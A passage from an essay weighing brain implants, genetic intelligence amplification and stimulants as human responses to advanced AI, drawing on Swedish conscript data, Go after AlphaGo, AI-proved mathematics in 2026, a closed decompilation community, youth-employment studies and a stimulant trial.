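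Altman has since co-founded a company, Merge Labs, in a personal capacity. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced that OpenAI would help fund it, and described brain interfaces with much higher bandwidth, supported by AI that infers a person's intent from limited and noisy signals. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture* reports that the company has $252 million but is still at an early research stage. If the interface depends on AI to interpret the signals, its output will be partly a guess at what the user means, and the user will need some way to notice when the guess is wrong.

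Implants might protect people by helping to align AI, even if they don't let people keep up with it. Pugnet (2026), in *Phase Lock*, a manifesto for brain-computer interfaces, argues that people can constrain AI from outside for only a few more years, and that afterwards only "alignment-by-integration" will last. The manifesto proposes, among other things, training AI on brain signals so that it learns what people value directly rather than from their writing. This is more promising than trying to match AI's speed, because a few thousand volunteers might supply the data for everybody. But brains also produce envy and passing impulses, so somebody would have to decide which signals count as values.

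#### A slow partner

Any hybrid of brain and machine still contains a brain. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, lists several advantages digital systems have over brains. These systems can have vastly more working memory, they already write and draw far faster than people, and developers can redesign them quickly, even after release.

Suppose a job has 100 steps and an AI needs one second for each. Working alone, it finishes in 100 seconds. If a person must approve ten of the steps and takes five minutes over each, the job takes almost 52 minutes. An implant that made her ten times faster would cut this to under seven minutes, still four times as long as the AI takes alone. If a new model then did each step in a tenth of a second, it would finish alone in 10 seconds. With her approvals the job would take 310 seconds, or 31 times as long, even though her implant worked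 as well as before.

A firm under pressure would drop her, as the firms in the gradual disempowerment story dropped their managers. Only a law or custom requiring human approval would keep her there, and such a rule could protect her even without an implant. The implant makes the rule easier to obey, so the rule might last longer. That is a real benefit, though much smaller than the parity Musk hopes for.

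### Making people clever enough to handle AI

Yudkowsky and Soares want companies to stop building superhuman AI until much abler people have worked out how to do it safely. They do not propose augmenting people to keep pace with AI. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares today's AI researchers with alchemists, who could not tell real knowledge from the feeling of having it. People can usually recover from such mistakes, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a mistake with superhuman AI would kill everyone. People one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice when they were fooling themselves, and might be right whenever they felt sure. In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, researchers cannot safely leave the job to AI, because an AI clever enough to solve the problem is clever enough to be dangerous, and people could not check its answer.

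Clever people might also reduce the danger without solving that problem. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the same website, suggests that they could design better treaties and institutions. They could also speed up medicine and science enough to leave less excuse for rushing to build superhuman AI.

Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, gives the fullest version of the case in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. One of his arguments is the "reversal test", a check for status quo bias that he takes from Bostrom. Making people less intelligent would surely not reduce the risk from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were exactly the best one, so more intelligence would probably reduce the risk.

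One objection to the first premise is that a species not intelligent enough to build computers would be in no danger from them. But we already have computers, and less intelligent people would have to manage them with less understanding. A better objection, which Benson-Tilsen raises himself, is that our institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a fast change in intelligence in either direction could damage those institutions. It would then be no coincidence if today's level of intelligence were the best one for now.

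He also argues that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. Anybody with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Extra brainpower should therefore help people who are trying to do good more than people who only have large effects. He adds that if amplification is widely available, it strengthens the majority that restrains dangerous people. If only a few have it, they can escape that restraint or stop wanting to behave well.

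He even sees an advantage in smarter AI developers. Most developers don't want to die, and smarter ones would recognize the danger of what they were building sooner. He concedes that very smart people can talk themselves into things, but thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes concrete. Developers would also find it harder to dismiss warnings from many people who were plainly smarter than they were. All this assumes that those people would share Benson-Tilsen's view of the danger. If they concluded that AI was fairly safe, their prestige would encourage developers to continue.

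### Whether there is time

Millidge expects genetically enhanced people to start solving problems like this one in 40 to 50 years, roughly between 2065 and 2075. He allows decades for developing the biotechnology and another twenty years for the children to grow up. He considers even ten years a long forecast for AI.

Devices for adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but it is not clear that they will be ready in time either. *We have to Upgrade*, a forum post written by mid-2023, urged people worried about AI to work on brain-computer interfaces and allowed about six years before humans lost control. Half of that time has passed, and implants are still in trials with a few dozen patients. A commenter in the discussion *Biological superintelligence a solution to AI safety* says, without citing evidence, that the general consensus is that good brain extensions will not arrive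 before AGI. Benson-Tilsen also argues that augmenting adults would not be faster, because an experiment on an adult brain may take a year and yields one result, whereas geneticists can learn from billions of people already alive.

Benson-Tilsen replies that nobody knows when AGI will come, so starting earlier has some value even if amplification will probably come too late. Suppose there is a fixed chance each year that somebody builds AGI, that it would be fatal, and that amplified people would prevent this if they were ready first. Having them ready in year 40 instead of year 50 then saves the world in every case where AGI would have arrived between those dates. Benson-Tilsen calculates this for yearly chances of 5% and 10%. The last row of the table extends his calculation to 20%.

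| Chance of AGI each year | Chance it comes before year 40 | Risk removed by being ready in year 40, not year 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87% | 5 percentage points |
| 10% | 98.5% | 1 percentage point |
| 20% | 99.99% | 0.01 percentage points |

Raising the chance of human survival by a percentage point matters a great deal, so the argument works on the first two rows. But the middle column shows that even there amplification is unlikely to succeed, because it depends on the small chance that AGI takes more than forty years. Benson-Tilsen thinks it is a mistake to be confident that AGI will arrive soon, partly because AI systems get most of their skill by copying human work and are poor at forming new concepts. That is harder to believe now that AI is solving mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

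He has two further answers. He guesses that with roughly $200 million to $1 billion, researchers might get strong genetic methods working within five to ten years, although the children would still have to grow up. And a credible plan for amplification might weaken the motive for building AGI today, since people could expect the same cures without the risk. A critic replied that companies build AGI because they think they can, and because they expect it to be cheaper and easier to control than any genius. The critic seems right about the companies, and the public may be no easier to persuade, since someone who has cancer now has little reason to be content with a cure in 2070.

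So the plan needs a decades-long pause in AI development, as Yudkowsky and Soares say themselves. They deny that amplification could work alongside an AI race. Governments able to enforce such a pause for forty years would already have removed much of the danger. Benson-Tilsen compares a pause without a plan to bailing out a boat and never mending the hull. That is a fair point, but the pause still has to come before the rest of the plan.

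### How amplification could backfire

In a companion essay, Benson-Tilsen listed every reason he could think of that amplification might increase the danger. He does not believe all of them, but he says some give him pause.

The most direct risk is that clever people might build dangerous AI sooner. He divides AI research into large training runs, which scale up known methods, and speculative work on new ones. The need for difficult ideas holds back the speculative work, so more geniuses would speed it up most. It is also harder to regulate, because an inspector can find a large data centre but not a few people with ordinary computers. Training runs would gain less from new ideas, but they offer money and prestige, which already attract talented people who have heard the warnings.

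Safety research might gain less from augmentation than work on making AI more powerful. Benson-Tilsen thinks safety research needs a few extraordinary minds and is hard to divide among many researchers, while work on making AI more powerful can also use large numbers of fairly clever people. Even if both sped up equally, they would finish in the same order, so if people were going to build a dangerous system before a safe one, they would still do so, but earlier.

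Regulation could also fall behind. Legislators lack public agreement more than they lack ideas, and making some people smarter doesn't speed up agreement much. As with tax evasion, there may be a threshold beyond which enforcers can't keep up with the people avoiding the rules. The first people to use amplification might also be inclined to ignore reasons for caution.

Benson-Tilsen suggests that the first people to gain a lot from amplification might form a fairly cohesive community. They would have unusual childhoods in common, and perhaps few other people they enjoyed talking to. Such a group could become powerful without planning to. Its members would recommend each other for jobs and fund each other's companies, and after thirty years they might hold most of the important posts. Unaugmented people would lose influence even if the group treated them kindly.

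#### Whether clever people are safer than clever machines

Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned" because the cleverest people have much the same basic social motives as everyone else. They accept that a power grab is reasonable to fear. They would reduce the risk by choosing visibly altruistic people, raising their intelligence slowly and placing them in well-designed institutions.

Millidge thinks the reverse is true. Developers can read much of an AI's reasoning, return it to an earlier version, retrain it, and copy a good system once they have one, but they can do none of this to a person. Each augmented child would be a separate risk, and a genetic experiment would take twenty years to produce a result. Some humans also scheme, and power corrupts many who seemed decent. If neuroscience advanced far enough for people to inspect and correct human minds, he adds, they could probably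 also build AI by copying the brain's methods, and would not need augmented humans.

Part of this disagreement is about how far to raise intelligence. Millidge has in mind people far outside the human range, while Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers only one or two steps beyond Einstein. Human motives are good evidence of how the second group would behave, but poor evidence for the first. Developers who copy a good AI system a million times get a million good ones, but if they have misjudged it, all the copies fail together. Augmented people would fail in different ways, and some would probably report the others.

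But an institution could choose altruists only if it controlled who gets augmented, and Benson-Tilsen assumes there will be no such control. He thinks restricting access would be both unworkable and wrong, so in his version ambitious and cruel people would get the same improvement as kind people.

### Cleverness without judgement

Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength. Unless the child also had an adult's self-control, the result would be a disaster. Amplification aimed at IQ might similarly give a society more power over the world without more wisdom about using it.

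One reader of the essay offered apparent evidence against amplifying intelligence. Assuming his own IQ was 145, he calculated that about 11 million people score higher, yet almost none of them are working to prevent an AI catastrophe. Ten years ago they might not have heard of the problem, but he argued that this is no longer a likely explanation. He concluded that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and act on it. If so, amplification would create new problems without relieving the shortage of strategic competence, which is humanity's worst.

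Benson-Tilsen disputed the count, which assumes that people everywhere score like those in the rich countries where psychologists set the scale. He partly agreed with the main point. He said that strategic competence, wisdom, philosophical depth and the ability to organise large groups each seem to need high intelligence plus some other trait that nobody has identified. In his view, extra IQ helps people with that trait achieve more, but those who lack it can compensate only inefficiently, by being very clever and working very hard.

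The reader's evidence is also weak because it assumes that a good strategist would work on AI risk. Some of the millions who don't may have found the arguments unconvincing, and others may have had a sick parent or a job they were good at. Nobody in the exchange had a measure of strategic competence that didn't depend on agreeing with them.

If Benson-Tilsen is right about the missing trait, the number of people amplified matters. Suppose one person in a thousand has the trait, whatever their IQ. Amplifying 100 children would most likely produce no great strategists, while amplifying 100,000 would produce about a hundred. This is roughly why he wants amplification on a large scale. It would also produce about 99,900 very clever people without the trait, some of whom might take jobs that add to the danger.

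Another commenter proposed funding free intelligence amplification on condition that parents also accept a moral improvement, such as more compassion. No such treatment exists, and the commenter recognized that it would be hard to decide who defines moral improvement. Rich parents could also avoid the condition by paying for the intelligence alone.

### Power from augmented people and power from AI

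In one forum exchange, a commenter argued that augmentation would concentrate power much as a superintelligence that obeys its owners would, because rich people and rich countries would get it first. Another commenter expected "similar issues but less extreme". The first conceded that the problems would come more slowly and were less likely to end in extinction, but thought the result would still be a grim world.

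Neither gave much evidence, but there are good reasons to think the reply is right about genetic amplification. A company with enough computers can start a thousand more AI workers in an afternoon. If a government used genetic amplification to produce a thousand more geniuses, its rivals and voters would have twenty years to respond while the children grew up. The price may also fall in that time. If uptake formed a continuum, as Benson-Tilsen expects, there would be no sharp line between rulers and ruled.

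Ownership may matter even more than speed. A thousand copies of an obedient AI all carry out one person's wishes, but a thousand geniuses have their own wishes, and some will refuse an order, leave for a competitor or talk to a newspaper. People's willingness to refuse orders stopped the Moscow coup in 1991, and augmentation would not remove that protection.

Slowness also has a drawback, because a genetic gap would take much longer to close. The case for a milder outcome is weaker for merging with AI. An implant that depends on AI could improve as fast as the software does, and a company that controlled the software would have some power over everyone with the implant. Merging might therefore advance as fast as AI and concentrate power in much the same way, while also requiring surgery.

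### The pressure on people who decline

If a few thousand amplified researchers made AI safe, they would make it safe for everybody. A woman who refused genetic selection for her children would benefit as much as one who chose it, just as people who never study medicine benefit from vaccines. Under the merge argument, she would have no such protection, because machines and the people who had merged with them would overtake anyone who declined. People would therefore face much more pressure to accept augmentation if its purpose were to keep up than if it were to solve a shared problem.

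Advocates of merging also say there is a deadline. Pugnet describes a brief window in which humanity can still set the terms of its integration with AI, after which "the choice is gone". Anyone who believes this has to decide before there is evidence on long-term safety, and will get an early device. Vance, in *The Merge*, a magazine story about Neuralink's first patient, notes that the first implant was by definition the worst the company would ever make. That patient was paralysed and had a great deal to gain, whereas a healthy accountant would run the same kind of risk to keep a job she already does well.

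FAI's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026), a think-tank commentary, observes that people describe the move beyond human limits as both a contest and fate, and assume that it will happen to everyone. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because nobody would need to urge a merge that was certain, and people can argue about whether to hold a contest. Altman now uses milder language. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", and The Nation (2026) contrasts this remark with his 2017 essay. A tool is easier to refuse than a merge, because its user can stop using it and start again later.

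Genetic amplification would bring pressure too, though for more ordinary reasons. Parents might choose it because other parents had, as in Bognar's example of the couples who both pay for height. A critic of Benson-Tilsen suggested that dictatorships might impose enhancements to become more competitive, and that democracies might then feel forced to do the same. Benson-Tilsen doubts that a state could control reproduction without large-scale violence, and favours international rules against the worst coercion, such as forcing people to have children.

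The same critic pointed out that children could blame their parents for not enhancing them. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this is a drawback, but thinks the objection would count against anything new that parents could give a child. His reply works for music lessons, because someone who missed them as a child can start at thirty. But someone whose parents refused genetic enhancement on principle can't reverse that decision as an adult, even if she doesn't share the principle.

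Laws can protect people who refuse augmentation from governments and employers more easily than from competition. Suppose hospitals begin to use surgeons with implants, who can follow an AI's warnings a second sooner and lose slightly fewer patients. A surgeon who declines an implant breaks no rule and is as skilled as she was the year before. A legislature could forbid hospitals from asking about implants, but her patients could still ask, and many would choose a surgeon who had one.

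## Records of existing gaps and of communities overtaken by AI

No hospital yet employs surgeons augmented with implants, so nobody can measure how many patients they would take from their colleagues. Indirect evidence comes from the large differences in ability that already exist between people, and from AI, which has overtaken the best human Go players and solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve. Sweden has good data on the differences between people because its army tested nearly every young man for decades and the state keeps records of what they went on to do and earn.

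### Intelligence and power in Sweden

Swedish conscripts, most of them aged 18, took a written test of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. Psychologists also interviewed them and scored traits such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The men had not yet started their careers, so having a powerful job could not have raised their scores.

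In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer linked the scores of 1.3 million men to company records from 2004 to 2010, when about 26,000 of them ran a company. The median chief executive of a large company, with assets above about $1.3 billion, had scored higher than 83% of men on the cognitive test, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. Doctors, lawyers and engineers scored slightly higher on average. The executives stood out more in the interview, where the median executive scored higher than 92% of men. The interview counted for nearly twice as much as the cognitive test in predicting who became a chief executive, and a centimetre of height counted for about as much as one IQ point.

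The executives' pay was much more unusual than their abilities. Chief executives of large companies earned about twelve times as much as the general population, and Adams and colleagues could attribute only a tenth of that premium to cognitive ability, interview score and height together. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of these three measures than the median large-company chief executive.

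These averages make intelligence look less important than it was. About 69% of the large-company chief executives came from the top quarter of scorers on the cognitive test, so a man in that quarter was nearly seven times as likely to reach such a post as a man in the other three quarters. If a quarter of a population were augmented and the same odds applied, the unaugmented three quarters would run only 31% of the large companies. They would have lost a good deal of power, but far from all of it.

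Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, used the same tests to study elected politicians. On the cognitive test, mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, or about 10 IQ points, and members of parliament scored 0.84, or about 13 points. Mayors scored the same as chief executives of firms with 25 to 250 employees but earned much less. Family background explained only part of the politicians' higher scores. They outscored their own brothers by 70% of the margin by which they outscored the population.

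Swedish politicians' parents were close to a cross-section of society in income and occupation, so parties could choose able candidates without choosing only from rich families. This was possible because ability existed in families of every income, and no family could buy its children a large gain in ability. If rich parents could buy large genetic gains, ability would follow wealth more closely, and parties that chose candidates on ability alone could fill parliament with the children of the rich.

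Researchers disagree about whether intelligence still matters among the highest earners. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their later pay. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

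Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains how luck could produce this pattern. One lucky break early in a career leads to another, and fairly able people vastly outnumber brilliant ones. If 100 brilliant men each have a one in ten chance of an enormous salary, and 9,900 fairly able men each have a one in a hundred chance, about 10 brilliant men and 99 fairly able men will get one, even though each brilliant man was ten times as likely to.

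Finnish data show no such plateau. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, found that average ability rose more and more steeply towards the top of the pay scale. The Finnish records mask the highest wages, which should, if anything, have flattened the curve. Terviö could not explain why Sweden looked different. He and two colleagues later found the same steepening in Norway. According to their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1% of earners were one standard deviation above men on median earnings in ability. The plateau may therefore be peculiar to Sweden or to one study. But the highest earners' average ability is roughly the same in all three countries, near an IQ of 115, which about one man in six reaches.

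This is fairly reassuring for someone worried about being left behind by cleverer people. Cleverer people often work for less clever ones, and people who score ten or fifteen points lower still have plenty of power. But the evidence comes from men in rich, well-governed countries, and the University of Amsterdam (2023) cautions that the Swedish plateau may not hold for other abilities, other countries or the whole workforce.

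The Swedish data also provide no evidence about abilities outside the human range. The best 4% of men all get the test's top mark, so an IQ of 127 and an IQ of 160 look the same in the data. Men with exceptional IQs are also too rare to fill many top posts, however good their chances are. A chief executive can direct cleverer engineers only because they can explain their work well enough for him to judge it. If they were as far beyond him as Chiang's metahumans are beyond human scientists, he might keep his title but would have to approve whatever they proposed.

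### Go after AlphaGo

Go players have lived alongside AI that far surpasses them, though only at their game, for longer than almost anyone else. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Se-dol four games to one, and people have not caught up since. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game of a three-game match against the program KataGo (이, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, 2026).

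Professional Go players began to play better once they could learn from machines. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used the Go program KataGo to compare a player's estimated chance of winning after each move with the chance after the best move the program could find. By this measure, human play barely changed for 66 years and then improved sharply after 2016.

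Players also became more adventurous. Every game has a first novel move, which creates a sequence nobody has played before. Before 2016, that move was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves on the study's index of quality. Afterwards it was only 0.09 points worse, and it tended to come earlier in the game.

Players must have learned something they could apply to unfamiliar positions, because memorising the machine's most common openings can't fully explain their improvement. When Shin and colleagues removed every move that matched the move KataGo would have played, the remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, although 99% of games had already left every known sequence by move 21.

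However, the study covered only the first 60 moves of each game, and Shin Jin-seo's loss to KataGo lasted 245 moves. In the discussion under the online essay *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, one participant argues that play after move 60 has not improved at all, and that professionals copy AI moves without understanding them. Another suggests that the opening may be where people can most easily use what AI has found. Both explanations are consistent with an improvement that fades as the game goes on. If the first is right, players depend on AI more than their results suggest.

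#### What the players lost

Lee Se-dol stopped playing professionally in 2019 and later said that AlphaGo had influenced his decision, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*. In August 2026 he said that he had lost his job to AI, but that there was no need to panic, as 연 reported in *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다"...이세돌 교수* (2026). He has lectured at a university, designed board games and appeared on television. *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo* (Lee Yoon-seo, 2026) describes his latest series, *Unemployed Lee Se-dol*, in which he tries work that AI cannot yet do, such as washing skyscraper windows and delivering yogurt drinks. His fame evidently protected his living standard, but an ordinary professional who lost heart in 2019 would have had to do such work without that protection.

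He seems to have lost his sense of purpose more than his income. He told MIT Technology Review that he had learned Go as an art, but "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art". *Article* (smatovic, 2026), a chess forum thread, includes the remark. Professionals also lost some of their authority, because champions used to be the best judges of a move and now any beginner with a laptop can correct them.

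Yet professional Go has survived. Financial News' *‘9 Years, 6 Months’* (2025) reports that a nine-year-old became Korea's youngest professional in December 2025, breaking a 63-year-old record. Shin Jin-seo is still a star, and he spends most of his waking hours before a match studying KataGo. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which his moves matched AI's 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for all players. Spectators presumably want to watch two people struggle, so a stronger machine does not put the players out of work, but few accountants have an audience that would protect their jobs in the same way.

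Amateurs who play online have also lost the certainty that their opponent is a person. A contributor to the same online discussion says that Go sites rarely punish players who use AI to cheat, and that some teachers in China let pupils use AI in practice games.

#### Whether the gap between players narrowed

Lee Se-dol thinks AI has widened the gap between stronger and weaker Go players, even though everyone can now study with the same superhuman AI. In a July 2026 lecture, he said this was because the top players use it better, according to 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026). Jo (2026), in *The Match of the Century Against AlphaGo*, reports that Lee expects AI to widen gaps in society too. In September, Lee said the difference between himself and Shin Jin-seo was like that between heaven and earth, as 장 reported in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (2026).

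Lee had been retired for seven years by then, so age and lack of practice may account for part of the difference, but his explanation is still plausible. The economist Loury (2026) argues that AI tends to make people who are trained to direct it more capable, and may replace those who are not. A strong player can work out why KataGo prefers a move, while a weak one may learn only which move it prefers. But a reader of *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* recalls an article crediting AI with an increase in the number of strong women players. If so, AI may have helped people who previously had less access to good teachers, even as the very best players pulled further ahead.

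### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematicians had much less time to adjust. The LessWrong writer djbinder listed the 100 open problems that mathematical papers mention most and found that 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI proofs (*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, December 2026). The earlier record was four in a year. On one day in October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, Retraction Watch reported that month. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859.

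The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of it. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports her judgement that the proof contains a completely new construction. Her years of study made her one of the very few people who could see what was original about it, but she had lost the chance to find this proof herself.

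In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to AI companies treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians really want. People who spend decades failing to prove a theorem often invent methods that are useful elsewhere. If a machine supplies the proof first, nobody may have a reason to develop those methods.

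The medallists owe their standing to solving hard problems, so they are not neutral. Their argument is also weaker if people can learn as much from a machine's proof as from looking for their own. In October Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a paper that refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems. A model at Anthropic had produced the proof, and they simplified and strengthened it. Their position resembles that of the human scientists in Chiang's story, who decipher metahumans' discoveries but never improve on them. Mathematicians may keep this role only for as long as people can still improve the machines' proofs.

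The dispute over credit is partly about pride, but it also affects careers, because universities hire and promote mathematicians for what they have proved. By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed an AI contribution, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

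Reserving credit for humans would protect mathematicians' formal status, but hiring committees still would not know how much of a candidate's work was her own. Young mathematicians without a reputation need committees to know that. Established professors are safer because universities also pay them to teach. So far, the profession has probably lost more influence than income. Mathematicians used to decide among themselves which problems deserved years of effort, and a company with enough computers can now make that choice without them.

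### A hobby without its community

A hobby shows how being overtaken by AI affects people's sense of purpose and companionship when their income is not at stake. People who decompile video games rebuild a finished program's source code in a form that people can read and change. This used to take volunteer teams years. By October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to do it. On 15 October the site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work, as 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (October 2026).

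Decompiling games suits AI agents unusually well. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) explains that a computer can automatically check the rebuilt game against the original. This means an agent can try thousands of versions overnight without needing a person to check its progress.

If the aim was to make more old games repairable and adaptable, the hobby has never done better. But many volunteers must also have enjoyed the slow work and the people they did it with. A newcomer could once take on a small piece of a game, ask an experienced member for help, and earn some respect by finishing it. Once an AI agent can do that piece in minutes, the experienced member has little reason to wait for the newcomer to finish it.

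Go players could keep machines out of their tournaments because the audience cares who chose the moves. People who want to play an old game on a new computer don't care who rebuilt the code, so banning AI would only have made the volunteers slower than everyone else. The closure of one site doesn't mean the hobby is over. A person working alone with AI can now attempt projects that once needed a team, but she has lost her colleagues.

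### Young workers in exposed jobs

Most workers don't have the fans of a champion or the tenure of a Fields medallist. If AI is already reducing the number of jobs for ordinary people, the first signs should appear among the young, because employers can stop hiring more easily than they can dismiss staff. Three studies from late 2026 looked for such signs in jobs that are highly exposed to AI, meaning AI could do many of their tasks.

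Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published *No Widespread Displacement* at Stanford in August 2026. The Banque de France published *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* in October 2026. Head Topics reported on a Statistics Canada study in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* in November 2026.

| Study | What it examined | Result |
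|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs | 19% below that of their peers |
| Banque de France | Permanent hiring of young people since late 2022, and total headcount | Hiring fell more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in headcount |
| Statistics Canada | Hiring in jobs with more and less exposure | No broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially; youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure |

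The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, and each year ten leave and are normally replaced by graduates. If it hires only five graduates one year, its graduate hiring halves but its headcount falls by just 5%. The French findings could describe an economy full of such firms. For a graduate looking for her first permanent job, the fall in hiring matters far more than the change in headcount.

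A gap between two groups can also open without anyone being dismissed. If employment of young people in exposed jobs stayed at 100 while employment among comparable workers grew from 100 to 123, the first group would end up 19% behind. Some young people would still have missed out on jobs that might otherwise have existed.

The Canadian result is harder to reconcile with the others. If youth hiring falls even in jobs that AI barely affects, something else, such as a weak economy, must be causing at least part of the decline, and it could be hurting young people in exposed jobs too. Comparing exposed jobs with other jobs corrects for this only if the other cause affects both equally, and it may not. For example, interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and software companies, which employ many young people in exposed jobs, cut back on hiring soon afterwards.

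The results may also differ because of real differences between the countries. French law makes permanent employees expensive to dismiss, so a cautious employer there would cut hiring first, and Canadian employers may have been slower to hand work to AI. None of the three results proves that an employer gave a young person's work to a machine. Together, they make it likely that AI has had a moderate effect on young people's chances in some exposed jobs, and unlikely that there has been a general collapse in employment so far.

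If AI is part of the cause, access to it may not protect the people who are losing out. A 23-year-old programmer can use the same AI assistant as her prospective boss. But if the assistant lets him do the work of two people, he has less reason to hire her, however well she uses it. She lacks experience, which she would normally gain by working. Loury gives the example of a junior analyst who accepts an AI's polished financial report at face value, where a more experienced colleague would question its assumptions. The colleague probably learned to do that by writing such reports himself, in the kind of job that people a few years younger than the analyst may not be offered.

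## Experiments on who gains from drugs, brain stimulation and AI help

The 23-year-old programmer and her prospective boss may have the same AI assistant, but she falls further behind if it helps him more. Experimenters can test for this by giving an aid to a random half of a group, having everyone do the same tasks, and checking whether weaker or stronger performers gained more.

An aid that helps weaker performers more compensates for something they lacked and narrows the gap, while one that helps stronger performers more amplifies the ability they already had and widens it. Suppose one clerk settles 40 claims a week and another settles 80. An aid that adds 20 claims to the first clerk's total and 5 to the second's compensates, and one that adds 5 and 20 amplifies. An aid that lets each settle a quarter more is harder to classify, because the second clerk still settles twice as many claims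 as the first, but the gap between them grows from 40 to 50.

Two artefacts can look like compensation. One is a ceiling effect. If the strongest people already score 97 out of 100 on a test, an aid can add at most three marks to their scores, however much it improves their thinking. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* found that the drug had no effect on thinking, but its volunteers scored at or near the maximum on the attention tests, so those tests could hardly have detected an improvement.

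The other artefact is regression to the mean. The worst fifth of performers on Monday will include some people who slept badly, and they will do better on Tuesday without any help. A trial can correct for this by checking how much the worst fifth of the unaided group improved.

### Stimulants

Some students and office workers take prescription stimulants to get more done. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested three of these drugs on forty healthy people aged 18 to 35. Each person took 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil and a placebo on four separate visits, in random order and at least a week apart. These doses are at the high end of what doctors prescribe.

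Ninety minutes later, the participants attempted eight "knapsack" problems, twice each. In each problem, they had to choose from 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, to find the most valuable set that stayed under a weight limit. The screen showed running totals, so success depended on searching sensibly and very little on arithmetic.

The drugs made people try harder. On methylphenidate, they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem, and almost as long on the easiest problems as they spent on the hardest ones when taking the placebo. They also moved more items in and out of the knapsack, but the average gain in value per move fell by as much as if the problems had become 1.5 steps harder on a scale from 0 to 4. People found the best answer about half the time with or without drugs, and the total value they packed was slightly lower on the drugs.

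The drugs hurt the strongest participants most. People whose moves were better than average on the placebo tended to make worse moves than average on each of the drugs, and vice versa. Bowman and colleagues found that the first full knapsack people tried was more random on the drugs. They think this randomness disrupted stronger participants' good methods, while weaker participants improved just by spending longer on the problem.

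Regression to the mean probably explains some of this reshuffling, since a participant who was lucky on her placebo day would tend to do worse on any other day. Bowman and colleagues reject that explanation because the order of sessions was random, but random order does not remove luck. Still, luck alone would only bring her back to the average, so a true reversal needs another cause. Forty people is a small sample for such a striking claim. It is also odd that people who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine, since the two drugs are thought to act on the brain in similar ways. Giving everyone the placebo twice would show how much the ranking changes by chance.

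*Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, a pilot study of healthy men, reported more favourable results. Methylphenidate improved memory for material learned a day earlier, caffeine improved sustained attention, and modafinil had no significant effect on any measure. The gains were small, and none came with a decline in another ability. So a student who refuses stimulants probably falls only slightly behind classmates who take them, at least on a single day's work. A drug that helped people revise for longer every day for a year might matter more, but a single-dose experiment cannot detect that.

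### Electrical stimulation

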